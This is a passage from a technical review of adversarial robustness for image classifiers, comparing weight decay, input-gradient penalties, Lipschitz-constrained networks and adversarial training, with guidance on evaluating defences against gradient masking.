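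Szegedy and colleagues' *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2014) linked adversarial examples to the largest factor by which a network can stretch a perturbation. Weight decay could limit this factor by shrinking the weights. But according to Galloway and colleagues, that paper and the one by Goodfellow and colleagues led later researchers to dismiss weight decay, because neither paper treated adversarial examples as a form of overfitting.

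In their one test on a network, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network, in which each hidden unit outputs the largest of several linear functions, to recognise handwritten digits. An ℓ1 penalty of only 0.0025 on the first layer left the training error above 5%. Smaller penalties let the network train properly but brought no benefit. Adversarial training worked on such networks with a budget of 0.25, a hundred times the 0.0025 penalty. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as support for their view that an ℓ1 penalty overstates the harm an attacker can do.

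The 2018 paper objects that this is a single result from one trial. Goodfellow and colleagues did not report the network's depth or training time, or make clear whether they had combined the penalty with adversarial training. These objections are fair. The 5% figure is also an error rate on training data, so it shows that the penalty prevented a good fit but doesn't show how the network would have performed under attack. But the paper still needed its own evidence that weight decay works in networks.

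### The claim that weight decay beats adversarial training

Galloway, Tanay and Taylor trained a four-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network had about 185,000 weights and no batch normalisation, and they used a weight decay of 0.001. They compared it with a well-known adversarially trained network by Madry and colleagues, which has 32 layers and more than 200 times as many weights.

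The main attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the input in repeated small steps that increase the network's loss, and moves it back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it. The usual budget for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, meaning each pixel value can change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. At that budget the large network was more accurate than the small one. The small network overtook it only at budgets above about 40/255, or 16% of the pixel range.

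The paper also tested the small network without weight decay. Under PGD attacks with budgets below 16/255, weight decay usually raised accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points, with a maximum of 6.8 points at 5/255. At larger budgets the network without weight decay did better, though accuracy was only about 15% at that point.

Galloway and colleagues appear to have trained both versions on PGD-attacked images after the first 50 epochs (passes through the training data). If so, the 3 to 6 points measure what weight decay adds to adversarial training, and the experiment did not test weight decay as the only defence.

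The small network did best when the changes were unlike those in the adversarial training. After random swaps of 26% of the pixel values, it classified 63% of images correctly, compared with 32% for the large adversarially trained network and 15% for a large network with ordinary training. But random swaps are noise, which is a much weaker test than an attack. When an attacker chose which values to change, the small network's advantage nearly disappeared. In a test on 100 images, an attacker who could change up to 1% of the values succeeded in 27% of attempts on the small network and 28% on the large one. In a test on ten images with a limit of 5%, the success rates were 88% and 89%.

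The paper's results suggest that training against one kind of attack can leave a network exposed to other changes, and that a small, regularised network may lose accuracy more gradually as the changes grow. Since the two networks also differ in depth, size and normalisation, the comparison cannot show how much of this more gradual loss is due to weight decay. Against an ℓ∞ attacker with the usual budget, the large, adversarially trained network does better. These results are too narrow to support the paper's conclusion that weight decay is superior because it stays stable over a wider range of conditions and reduces every kind of error on new data.

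### Weight decay with and without batch normalisation

In their 2019 paper, Galloway, Tanay, Taylor and two other researchers provide better evidence that weight decay can help by itself. They first measure how batch normalisation affects networks with ordinary training. The table gives the accuracy of several networks without an attack and under ℓ∞ PGD attacks.

| Data and network | Clean, without batch norm | Clean, with batch norm | Attacked, without batch norm | Attacked, with batch norm |
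|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, 8 layers | 92.6% | 94.5% | 27% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 layers | 87.9% | 88.7% | 53% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10, 13 layers | 91.7% | 93.0% | 40% | 29% |
| ImageNet, 16 layers (correct class among top five guesses) | 90.4% | 91.5% | 33% | 22% |

Batch normalisation slightly improves clean accuracy in every row and makes the networks much easier to attack. However, the attacks are weak. The CIFAR-10 budget is 0.03 standard deviations of the pixel values, or roughly 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget. The 53% therefore does not mean that an ordinary network without batch normalisation can match an adversarially trained one.

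Galloway and colleagues then added weight decay to a network with two hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels. They set the weight decay strength to 0.01, a value they had tuned on a linear model, and tested the network with an ℓ∞ attack limited to 0.1 standard deviations.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Neither batch normalisation nor weight decay | 98.2% | 53% |
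| Batch normalisation only | 98.2% | 9% |
| Weight decay only | 97.6% | 88% |
| Both | 96.2% | 66% |

Without batch normalisation, weight decay prevents about three quarters of the errors under attack and lowers clean accuracy by 0.6 points. It also helps the network with batch normalisation, which has only one normalised hidden layer, but lowers its clean accuracy by 2 points. These networks had no adversarial training, so the gains come from weight decay itself.

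Weight decay also removed the effect of image size. When the network without batch normalisation was trained without weight decay, its accuracy under attack fell from 67% to 48% as the images grew from 28 × 28 to 84 × 84 pixels. With weight decay, accuracy was 88% at both 56 × 56 and 84 × 84. The paper concludes that networks need not become more vulnerable as their inputs gain dimensions. As with Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits, though, the result may not carry over to inputs whose extra features are mostly noise.

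These results come from a favourable setting. Handwritten digits are easy to separate, the network is shallow, and the perturbation budget is roughly 3% of the pixel range, about an eighth of what Goodfellow and colleagues used against logistic regression. According to the paper, its attacks were not meant as a formal security evaluation.

### Weight decay alone on a modern network

In October 2026, Lunk and colleagues tested weight decay alone in a harder setting. They trained ResNet-18, a widely used 18-layer network, on unaltered CIFAR-10 images with a range of weight-decay strengths, then attacked each network with 20 steps of PGD and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Weight decay gave no robustness at any strength.

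Adversarial training gives the same type of network substantial protection at this budget. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-18 that correctly classified 82.5% of clean images and 53.6% of images under a ten-step PGD attack. Its accuracy was 48.5% under AutoAttack, a stronger test that combines four attacks. Larger networks in the same study reached about 54%. Because these results are from 2020, they probably understate the gap today.

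The results of the digit and ResNet-18 experiments are compatible. The photographs are harder to classify, and the perturbation budget is large for them. A ResNet-18 also normally has batch normalisation after every convolutional layer, so weight decay can shrink most of its weights without changing what it computes. Neither paper separates the effects of these differences, but a deep, normalised network is still likely to give a result closer to that of the ResNet-18.

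Lunk and colleagues' theory suggests another reason why weight decay cannot replace adversarial training. They studied classifiers with one hidden layer and a close variant of adversarial training that includes weight decay. They let the numbers of training examples and hidden units go to infinity while δ and λ shrank to zero at the same rate. In this limit, training selects, from among the most accurate classifiers, one with the smallest value of

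average of ‖∇f(x)‖* over the data + α × [f]

The gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast the output changes with each feature at x, so it corresponds to β in a linear model. The asterisk marks the dual of the attacker's norm, α is the limit of λ/δ, and [f] is essentially the smallest weight-decay penalty of any network that computes f.

Adversarial training produces the first term, which depends on the attacker's norm and the network's behaviour near the data, while weight decay produces the second, which depends on neither. For a linear classifier under an ℓ∞ attack, the sum reduces to ‖β‖₁ + α‖β‖₂, where adversarial training supplies the ℓ1 penalty that matches the attack and weight decay supplies a ridge-like penalty.

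### Weight decay as part of adversarial training

Weight decay matters more in adversarial training than many researchers assumed. Pang and colleagues listed the settings of 21 published methods for CIFAR-10. Four used a weight decay of 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. They then trained the same 34-layer network with each value, using PGD attacks with a budget of 8/255.

| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Under ten-step PGD | Under AutoAttack |
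|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.9% | 49.5% | 46.4% |
| 0.0002 | 86.1% | 52.1% | 48.7% |
| 0.0005 | 86.1% | 56.6% | 52.2% |

Raising the weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.0005 adds almost six points of accuracy under AutoAttack and hardly changes clean accuracy. A developer who tuned λ on clean images would see no reason to prefer either value. Ordinary cross-validation has the same weakness in ridge regression.

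The effect was large enough to distort comparisons between defences. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness, was published with a weight decay of 0.0002. When Pang and colleagues raised this to 0.0005, accuracy under AutoAttack rose by two to three percentage points in most of their paired runs, and the retrained networks beat the best results then on the AutoAttack leaderboard. Two forms of adversarial training that need less computation gained a little over one point each.

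The gain seems to come from less overfitting and wider margins. With a smaller weight decay, the network learned faster at first, but its accuracy under attack began to fall earlier. Pang and colleagues reported the best checkpoint of every run, so the table already allows for some of this difference. A weight decay of 0.0005 kept its advantage even when they lowered the learning rate before overfitting began. In cross-sections of the input space, the networks with more weight decay also had decision boundaries further from the data.

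The best weight decay value depends on the network. Pang and colleagues used 0.00005 for several activation functions (the function φ between layers), including tanh, because 0.0005 gave much worse results. In *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, stronger weight decay during adversarial training narrowed the gap between training and test performance but worsened the fit to the training data, and training failed completely at 0.01.

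### Limited help against robust overfitting

Adversarially trained networks overfit in a way that ordinary networks usually do not. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a large network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Its test accuracy under attack peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even as accuracy on the attacked training images kept improving. Clean test accuracy rose slightly during the decline, so monitoring clean accuracy alone would have missed it. Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting and found it on four image datasets, under both ℓ∞ and Euclidean attacks.

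Weight decay looks like the standard remedy, so the experiments tested ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties over a wide range of strengths on an 18-layer network and compared them with early stopping, which keeps the version of the network that does best under attack on 1,000 held-out images. The table gives test accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255. The "best checkpoint" column is slightly optimistic because it uses the checkpoint with the highest test accuracy under attack.

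| Method | End of training | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 53.1% | 53.3% |
| ℓ1 penalty, best strength | 47.0% | 51.4% |
| ℓ2 penalty, best strength | 44.8% | 53.6% |

An appendix to the paper gives 48.6% for the ℓ2 penalty at the end of training instead of 44.8%, but both figures are well below the result of early stopping. Weak penalties left the overfitting in place, and strong ones removed it only by making the network fit so poorly that its training and test accuracy under attack were equally low.

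Rice and colleagues found that adding an ℓ2 penalty to early stopping gained at most 0.3 points over early stopping alone. They searched upwards in large steps from their normal weight decay of 0.0005, whereas Pang and colleagues, who gained six points, compared smaller values. Together, the two studies suggest that adversarial training needs a moderate amount of weight decay and gains little from much more.

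Adding data helped much more than increasing the penalty. When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 previously unlabelled images, with labels from an ordinary classifier, the best checkpoint reached 59.8%.

A fixed λ may also be too strong at one stage of training and too weak at another. *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* therefore adjusts λ at every step, according to the size of the loss gradient relative to the size of the weights, to try to reduce robust overfitting without finding one value that suits the whole run. Sabelli's analysis of linear regression gives some reason to expect a changing λ to work better, because adversarial training in that setting behaved like ridge with a λ that changed as the fit improved. The analysis does not cover deep networks.

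### The collapse of fast adversarial training

PGD training is slow because every example needs several attack steps. Fast adversarial training uses only one, but it can fail suddenly through catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the single-step attack used in training and loses all resistance to stronger ones.

In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026), for example, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using single-step attacks with a budget of 16/255. At its best checkpoint, the network classified 26% of images correctly under a ten-step PGD attack. By the end of training, its accuracy was 77% under the single-step attack and zero under PGD.

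Over three runs, adding an ℓ2 penalty did not stop the network from losing its robustness late in training. Limiting the size of individual weights helped for a while, but the network could collapse again at any point.

Zhao and colleagues had noticed that collapsed networks contain a few weights far larger than the others in their layer. An ℓ2 penalty shrinks every weight by the same proportion, so it does not single these out. Their own penalty does. If w̄ is the average absolute weight in a layer, a weight w adds approximately

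exp(|w − w̄|/w̄ − 10) × |w − w̄|

The penalty barely affects a weight that differs from w̄ by twice w̄, because it multiplies that distance by about 0.0003. For a difference of twelve times w̄, the multiplier is about 7. With this penalty, all three runs stayed stable, and final accuracy was 36% under the ten-step attack but only 16% under AutoAttack. The method therefore prevented the collapse but did not make the network safe at this large budget.

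This brief comparison covered one setting and does not rule out that another ℓ2 strength would have worked. It does show that a developer cannot rely on ordinary weight decay to keep fast adversarial training stable.

### When to use weight decay

Weight decay alone is worth trying when the network is shallow, has little or no normalisation, and faces an attacker limited to small perturbations. In the digit experiment, it gave a large gain for almost no extra computation. The developer should tune λ on attacked validation images and check that the gain holds under a multi-step attack. If batch normalisation is optional, the developer should also test without it, since removing it made a large difference in the 2019 experiments.

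Developers should not count weight decay as protection against adversarial inputs in a deep network with batch normalisation, though they may still want it for its effect on ordinary accuracy. Against an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 8/255 on photographs, the evidence favours adversarial training by a wide margin.

Adversarial training should normally include weight decay. For image networks like those that Pang and colleagues tested, 0.0005 is a sensible starting point, and a search might run from 0.00005 to 0.005. Developers should choose the strength by accuracy under attack, because clean accuracy hardly changes over part of this range. A thousand validation images are enough for early stopping, but not for comparing strengths that perform similarly. When accuracy is near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so a developer can detect a six-point difference between two strengths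 but not a one-point difference.

Early stopping is still necessary at the best λ. With fast adversarial training, the developer should also run a multi-step attack after every epoch, since accuracy under the single-step attack can stay high after the network has lost its robustness to multi-step attacks. Anyone comparing two defences should tune weight decay separately for each, or at least use the same value for both. Otherwise a difference of several points may come from λ rather than the defences.

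## Penalising a network's sensitivity to its inputs, and testing the gain

Weight decay shrinks a network's weights in the hope that the output will respond less to changes in the input. A more direct method penalises that response itself, measured at each training example. When an attacker can make only small changes to the input, such penalties can protect a network almost as well as adversarial training. They also make its robustness easier to overestimate, because many attacks rely on the same gradients that the penalties shrink.

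### The dual norm of the input gradient

Let ℓ(x) be a network's loss on the input x with its correct label. The gradient ∇ℓ(x) lists how fast the loss changes with each feature, so for a small perturbation

ℓ(x + Δx) ≈ ℓ(x) + ∇ℓ(x)ᵀΔx

The last term is linear in Δx, just as βᵀΔx is in a linear model. The largest value it can take within the budget is therefore δ times the dual norm of the gradient:

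max over ‖Δx‖ ≤ δ of ℓ(x + Δx) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ‖∇ℓ(x)‖*

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) derives this formula and uses its right side, with the second term's weight halved, as a training objective. The penalty is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient for ℓ∞ attacks and the ℓ2 norm for Euclidean attacks.

In a linear model with squared error, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is −2eβ, where e is the residual. The penalised loss is then e² + 2δ|e|‖β‖*, while the exact worst case is e² + 2δ|e|‖β‖* + δ²‖β‖*². The gradient penalty includes the cross term that ridge leaves out but omits the squared term. In logistic regression the gradient is −yβ/(1 + exp(margin)), so the penalty fades on examples that the model classifies correctly and confidently, as the norm term does in adversarial training.

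The missing term can matter substantially. With β = (3, 4), a residual of 1 and a Euclidean budget of 0.1, the approximation gives a worst-case squared error of 2, while the exact value is 2.25. With a residual of zero, the gradient is zero, so the approximation gives an error of zero, but the attacker can still cause a squared error of 0.25.

The approximation fails because the loss curves within the budget. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, write ω(δ) for the most by which the loss can exceed its linear approximation anywhere within a distance δ. The worst loss is then at most

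ℓ(x) + δ‖∇ℓ(x)‖* + ω(δ)

For a smooth loss, the bound on ω(δ) is proportional to δ². Doubling δ doubles the gradient term but quadruples the bound, so a penalty on the gradient alone should work best against small attacks.

Jacobian penalties shrink the gradients of the class scores instead of the gradient of the loss. In linear regression this means penalising ‖β‖*, which doesn't vanish when the model fits exactly. Other methods target ω(δ) by penalising the curvature of the loss or its departure from a straight line. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested a Jacobian penalty alongside their own. At high strengths, the Jacobian penalty reduced accuracy more than theirs did for the same protection.

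### Computing the penalty

When the loss includes a penalty on its gradient with respect to the input, training has to differentiate twice, first with respect to the input and then with respect to the weights. This technique dates from the early 1990s and is known as double backpropagation. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017) used it to add the penalty λ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₂² to the loss.

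Finlay and Oberman avoid the second differentiation by taking a short step and measuring how much the loss changes:

‖∇ℓ(x)‖₂² ≈ ((ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x)) / h)²

Here d is a unit vector along the gradient, and the step length h is 0.01. For ℓ∞ attacks, the step follows the signs of the gradient instead, which estimates the gradient's ℓ1 norm. Estimating the norm this way was roughly 50% faster than double backpropagation on CIFAR-10 networks. Because the step has a positive length, the estimate also includes some of the curvature, so the penalty discourages curvature too.

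Adversarial training evaluates the loss at the perturbed input instead of extrapolating from the original one. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, 2015) describes a single-step version, which uses the linear approximation to choose the perturbation and then trains the network on the perturbed example. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, to first order, training on an equal mixture of clean and attacked losses is the same as adding (δ/2)‖∇ℓ(x)‖* to the clean loss, so any difference between the two methods must come from the curvature of the loss.

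### Results beside adversarial training

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that gradient penalties and PGD adversarial training produced the same trade-off between clean accuracy and vulnerability when the perturbations were very small. They trained networks with six convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of the usual 8/255.

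The choice between penalising the ℓ1 and the ℓ2 norm of the gradient also made no difference. The two norms were almost exactly proportional across the networks tested, as one would expect if the gradient is spread over many pixels. A linear model with a few strong features behaves quite differently, so this finding doesn't justify ignoring the attacker's norm in general.

In the same experiments, gradient norms were much larger on test images than on training images, and the gap widened as training went on. Because of this overfitting, a small penalty at the end of training is weak evidence that gradients will be small on new inputs.

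Ross and Doshi-Velez compared the penalty with one-step adversarial training, a weak baseline by later standards, on three image datasets of digits and letters. Against perturbations computed on other networks, the penalised networks generally did better when the perturbations were large, while adversarial training sometimes did slightly better on perturbations no larger than those it had trained on. But perturbations computed from the penalised networks' own gradients still fooled them. On the house-number dataset, combining the two defences worked best against most of the attacks.

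Finlay and Oberman used a stronger one, with seven attack steps. They penalised the squared ℓ1 norm of the gradient, ran four different attacks on each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each. The table shows their error rates converted to accuracies.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ attack, 2/255 | ℓ∞ attack, 8/255 | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
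| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |
| Adversarial training, budget 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
| Adversarial training, budget 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |

The penalty clearly works. At λ = 1, it beats adversarial training with a budget of 8/255 on clean images and under the weaker attack. However, adversarial training with a budget of 2/255 beats both penalised networks in all three accuracy columns. The penalty's main advantage is that training takes about half as long. Finlay and Oberman put its shortfall in robustness at about 5%, which fits the comparison with the smaller training budget. Compared with the larger budget, the shortfall is nearly 13 points under the 8/255 attack.

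Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) later found a much smaller gap on a harder task, classifying ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, they penalised the ℓ1 norm of the gradient during training and tested the networks using AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

| Network | Training | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
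| Swin transformer | Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 51.6% |
| Swin transformer | Adversarial | 77.2% | 56.1% |
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | Gradient penalty | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | Adversarial | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| ResNet-50 with GeLU | Gradient penalty | 60.3% | 30.0% |
| ResNet-50 with GeLU | Adversarial | 59.3% | 32.6% |

ReLU is the activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1. GeLU is a smooth version of it, and the Swin transformer also uses smooth activations. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues argue that the jumps make the penalty non-smooth, so gradient descent is not guaranteed to reduce it. Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation raised robust accuracy by about 23 points with the penalty, but by only one point with adversarial training. Finlay and Oberman's networks used ReLU and still trained well, so ReLU does not always prevent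 the penalty from working. Their finite step may have helped, because it averages the slope over a short distance.

On the Swin transformer, the penalty trailed adversarial training by 0.4 points at 1/255, 1.2 points at 2/255 and 4.5 points at 4/255. Curvature would produce this pattern, though the first two gaps might have been wider if adversarial training had targeted those smaller budgets. Training with the penalty took 63% as long per batch as three-step adversarial training. A stronger penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.5% and lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

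*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) reports the same dependence on the perturbation budget for another local penalty, computed from the pattern of active hidden units. On handwritten digits, the penalty matched 40-step adversarial training against perturbations up to 1.2% of the image's Euclidean length, but did worse against larger ones.

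### Limiting how far each layer can stretch its input

A gradient penalty acts only at the training examples. To limit the response everywhere, one needs the network's Lipschitz constant L, the smallest number such that moving the input by any distance moves the output by at most L times that distance. For a linear model and Euclidean distance, L is ‖β‖₂. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, show that the average worst-case squared error of any model under a Euclidean attack is at most

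(root mean squared error + Lδ)²

This is the earlier expression for linear regression, with L in place of the norm of the weights. In a network, however, finding L exactly is NP-hard (*LiST*, 2026). The usual substitute is the bound from the last section, the product of the layers' spectral norms (their maximum stretches).

Penalising spectral norms avoids one fault of weight decay, which shrinks even a rotation. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe an early alternative, Parseval networks, which add for each weight matrix W the penalty

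(λ/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖_F²

This is zero when W preserves the length of every vector, as a rotation does.

A penalty only pulls the matrices towards this condition. If each of 50 layers ends with a spectral norm of 1.02, the product of the norms is 2.7, not 1. Later methods therefore build the limit into the network. One divides each matrix by an estimate of its spectral norm. Another computes W as exp(θ − θᵀ), where θ is an unrestricted matrix. Multiplying a vector by W preserves its length, so ordinary training of θ cannot break the limit.

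Both approaches can reduce accuracy on clean inputs. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), a penalty of this general type raised clean accuracy by 0.12 percentage points on handwritten digits but lowered it by 2.66 points on CIFAR-10. According to Johnson and Rim, the likely cause is that layer-by-layer limits restrict the network more than robustness requires, because the product of the spectral norms usually overstates the network's true maximum stretch.

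### Certificates from a known Lipschitz constant

In return, a known L gives a guarantee for each prediction, called a certificate. A Euclidean perturbation of length δ moves the vector of class scores by at most Lδ. It reduces the leading class's advantage over another class most efficiently by lowering one score and raising the other equally, which changes the difference by √2 Lδ. The predicted class therefore cannot change within a distance of

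(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 L)

If the two scores are 2.0 and 1.3, the certified distance is about 0.49 when L = 1 and 0.0049 when L = 100. Multiplying all the scores by ten also multiplies L by ten, so the distance stays the same. A large margin alone is therefore little evidence of robustness. Brau and colleagues give an example in which, on one CIFAR-10 image, an ordinary network's margin fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of 0.07, while a network with L = 1 had a certified distance of 0.24.

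The certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong. Certified accuracy therefore counts only test examples whose predictions are both correct and certified at the stated budget. The true accuracy under attack lies between certified accuracy and the accuracy measured under any particular attack within that budget, so reporting both figures bounds it.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report the highest certified accuracies in their comparison of Lipschitz-constrained networks. The table compares their best results for Euclidean attacks with those of BRONet, a leading design from 2025.

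| Data | Budget | BRONet: clean | BRONet: certified | LipNeXt: clean | LipNeXt: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 87.2% | 78.3% | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 | 87.2% | 54.5% | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 | 61.6% | 49.1% | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | 41.2% | 29.0% | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% | 57.0% | 41.2% |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, LipNeXt and BRONet were both trained with extra computer-generated images. Much of LipNeXt's improvement over BRONet comes from its size, since it has 512 million weights on these datasets and BRONet has 68 million. When each has about 65 million weights and no extra images, LipNeXt certifies 71.2% of CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 36/255 and BRONet certifies 70.6%. On ImageNet, with a budget of 1, LipNeXt certifies only 22.4% of images.

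These Euclidean budgets are much smaller than they look next to the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a perturbation within that ℓ∞ budget can have a Euclidean length of up to 443/255. A Euclidean certificate at 108/255 covers every ℓ∞ attack only up to 1.95/255, so LipNeXt's 55.8% is a guarantee against ℓ∞ attacks about a quarter of the usual size. According to Brau and colleagues, the best adversarially trained network classifies 74% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack, but without a guarantee.

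Lipschitz constraints are one of two leading ways to certify robustness to Euclidean attacks, as *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) explains. The other, randomised smoothing, takes a vote among the network's predictions on many noisy copies of the input. It works with any network, but it is slow and its guarantee holds only with high probability. For ℓ∞ attacks, researchers often combine special training with a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no allowed perturbation changes the answer. Standard transformers are poorly suited to Lipschitz certificates because attention, their central operation, has no finite Lipschitz constant.

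Errors in the code that computes a certificate can also make the certificate wrong. A common method of estimating a spectral norm approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives an underestimate. If the estimate is 5% too low for each of 20 layers, the product of the norms is too small by a factor of about 2.8, and the certified distances are too large by the same factor. Brau and colleagues describe a flawed certifier that certified a model as robust on 98.42% of handwritten digits, although attacks within the certified distance succeeded on more than the remaining 1.58%.

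### When flat gradients hide nearby errors

Without a certificate, the evidence for a defence is that attacks on it fail. They may fail because the network is robust or because its gradients don't help the attack find adversarial inputs. Researchers call the second case gradient masking or obfuscated gradients.

Ross and Doshi-Velez found a clear example of this in defensive distillation, which trains a network with its scores divided by a large number, here 50, and then removes the division. A margin of 5 during training becomes a margin of 250 in use. The factor on the logistic loss gradient falls from 0.007 to about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The fast gradient sign method uses the sign of the gradient, so it returns the image unchanged. In their tests, the distilled networks appeared to resist such attacks on two of the three data sets, but perturbations computed on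 other networks fooled them as easily as they fooled undefended networks, and often more easily.

Multiplying every score by 50 doesn't move the decision boundary or change any prediction, just as rescaling β doesn't in a linear classifier. Dividing the scores is misleading in the opposite way, because their gradients shrink but so do the differences between them, leaving each input as close to the boundary as before. Finlay and Oberman conclude that small gradients help only if the correct class keeps a large lead and ω(δ) is also small.

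A network can also be flat at an input and steep just beyond it. Suppose an example has a single feature, x = 0, and a correct answer requires a positive score. A ReLU network with the score

1 − 100 max(0, x − 0.01)

has a gradient of zero at the example, so a gradient penalty there is zero too. Moving x to 0.03 lowers the score to −1. An attack that starts at x = 0 and follows the gradient has no direction to follow and reports that the example is safe.

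Gradient penalties deserve particular suspicion because they reward flatness at exactly the points where a simple attack begins. Johnson and Rim recount a survey of defences from one conference, which found that most relied on obfuscated gradients and that attackers could get around them. Not every penalty has this fault. Finlay and Oberman tested theirs with an attack that uses no gradients, and the AutoAttack results of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also include such an attack.

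### Checking a robustness result

Most standard checks compare two attacks, one of which should be at least as strong as the other. A multi-step attack should succeed at least as often as a one-step attack with the same budget. An attack with full access to the network should succeed at least as often as one that only observes its outputs, or one that reuses perturbations made for another network. If the supposedly weaker attack succeeds more often, the stronger one is not working properly, and its result overstates the network's robustness.

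Adding more attack steps and random starting points should eventually stop lowering the network's accuracy. If accuracy is still falling when the test ends, the reported figure is too high. In the one-feature example, an attack starting from a random point beyond 0.01 would have a slope to follow from its first step.

Accuracy should also fall towards zero as the attack budget grows, as *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) explains. With a budget of half the pixel range, an attack can turn every image the same grey, so accuracy well above chance suggests that the test is faulty.

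AutoAttack combines several of these checks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four components: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes, an attack that searches for the nearest decision boundary, and a random search that needs no gradients. One of the PGD versions uses a loss that doesn't change when all the scores are rescaled, so it avoids the problem seen with distillation. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) calls the suite a standard response to the many inflated claims that went undetected in earlier tests.

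A fixed suite of attacks can still miss a weakness specific to a new defence, so the evaluation should include an adaptive attack, designed to break the defence with full knowledge of how it works. Using several attacks also helps. In Finlay and Oberman's tests, PGD found the closest adversarial image in most cases, but one of the other three attacks did so for a significant share of images.

Linear models need none of this, because their worst-case error has an exact formula.

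### A fair comparison between a penalty and its rivals

A comparison of defences can mislead even when every attack is strong. In Finlay and Oberman's tests with Euclidean attacks, fooling their most heavily penalised CIFAR-10 network took an average perturbation of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for the best adversarially trained network. This does not show which method is better against such attacks, because the penalty used the gradient norm that matches them, while the adversarial training had used ℓ∞ attacks. The penalised network was also less accurate on clean images, at 79.7% against 83.7%.

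The following procedure avoids these problems.

1. Before fitting anything, state the attacker's norm, the budget in the units of the inputs, and what the attacker knows.
2. Choose the candidates. They should include a model with no penalty, a model that ignores its inputs, the usual ridge or weight-decay baseline, a penalty matched to the attacker's norm, and at least one method built for the attack, normally adversarial training. Networks should share an architecture and training data.
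3. Tune every candidate on attacked validation data, with a similar number of trials for each. For adversarial training, this includes the training budget, the weight decay and the stopping time.
4. Compare the candidates at the same clean accuracy, or plot clean accuracy against attacked accuracy for every setting.
5. Measure the final result on unused test data. For linear models, use the exact formulas. For networks, use a strong test suite and an adaptive attack, and add certified accuracy where a certificate exists.
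6. Repeat the training with several random seeds, and report the spread and the training time.

A linear model shows how much the third step and the choice of penalty can matter. Suppose it has 101 uncorrelated Gaussian features, each with variance 1. One feature has a true weight of 1, the other 100 have true weights of 0.05, and the noise has variance 1. The attacker knows the outcomes and makes ℓ∞ perturbations with δ = 0.1. With unlimited data, the Gaussian formula for adversarial risk gives these results.

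| Model | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge tuned on clean data (λ = 0) | 1.00 | 2.32 |
| Prediction of the mean | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Ridge tuned under attack (λ ≈ 0.9) | 1.28 | 1.95 |
| Lasso tuned under attack (λ ≈ 0.19) | 1.26 | 1.43 |
| Adversarial training (δ = 0.1) | 1.26 | 1.43 |

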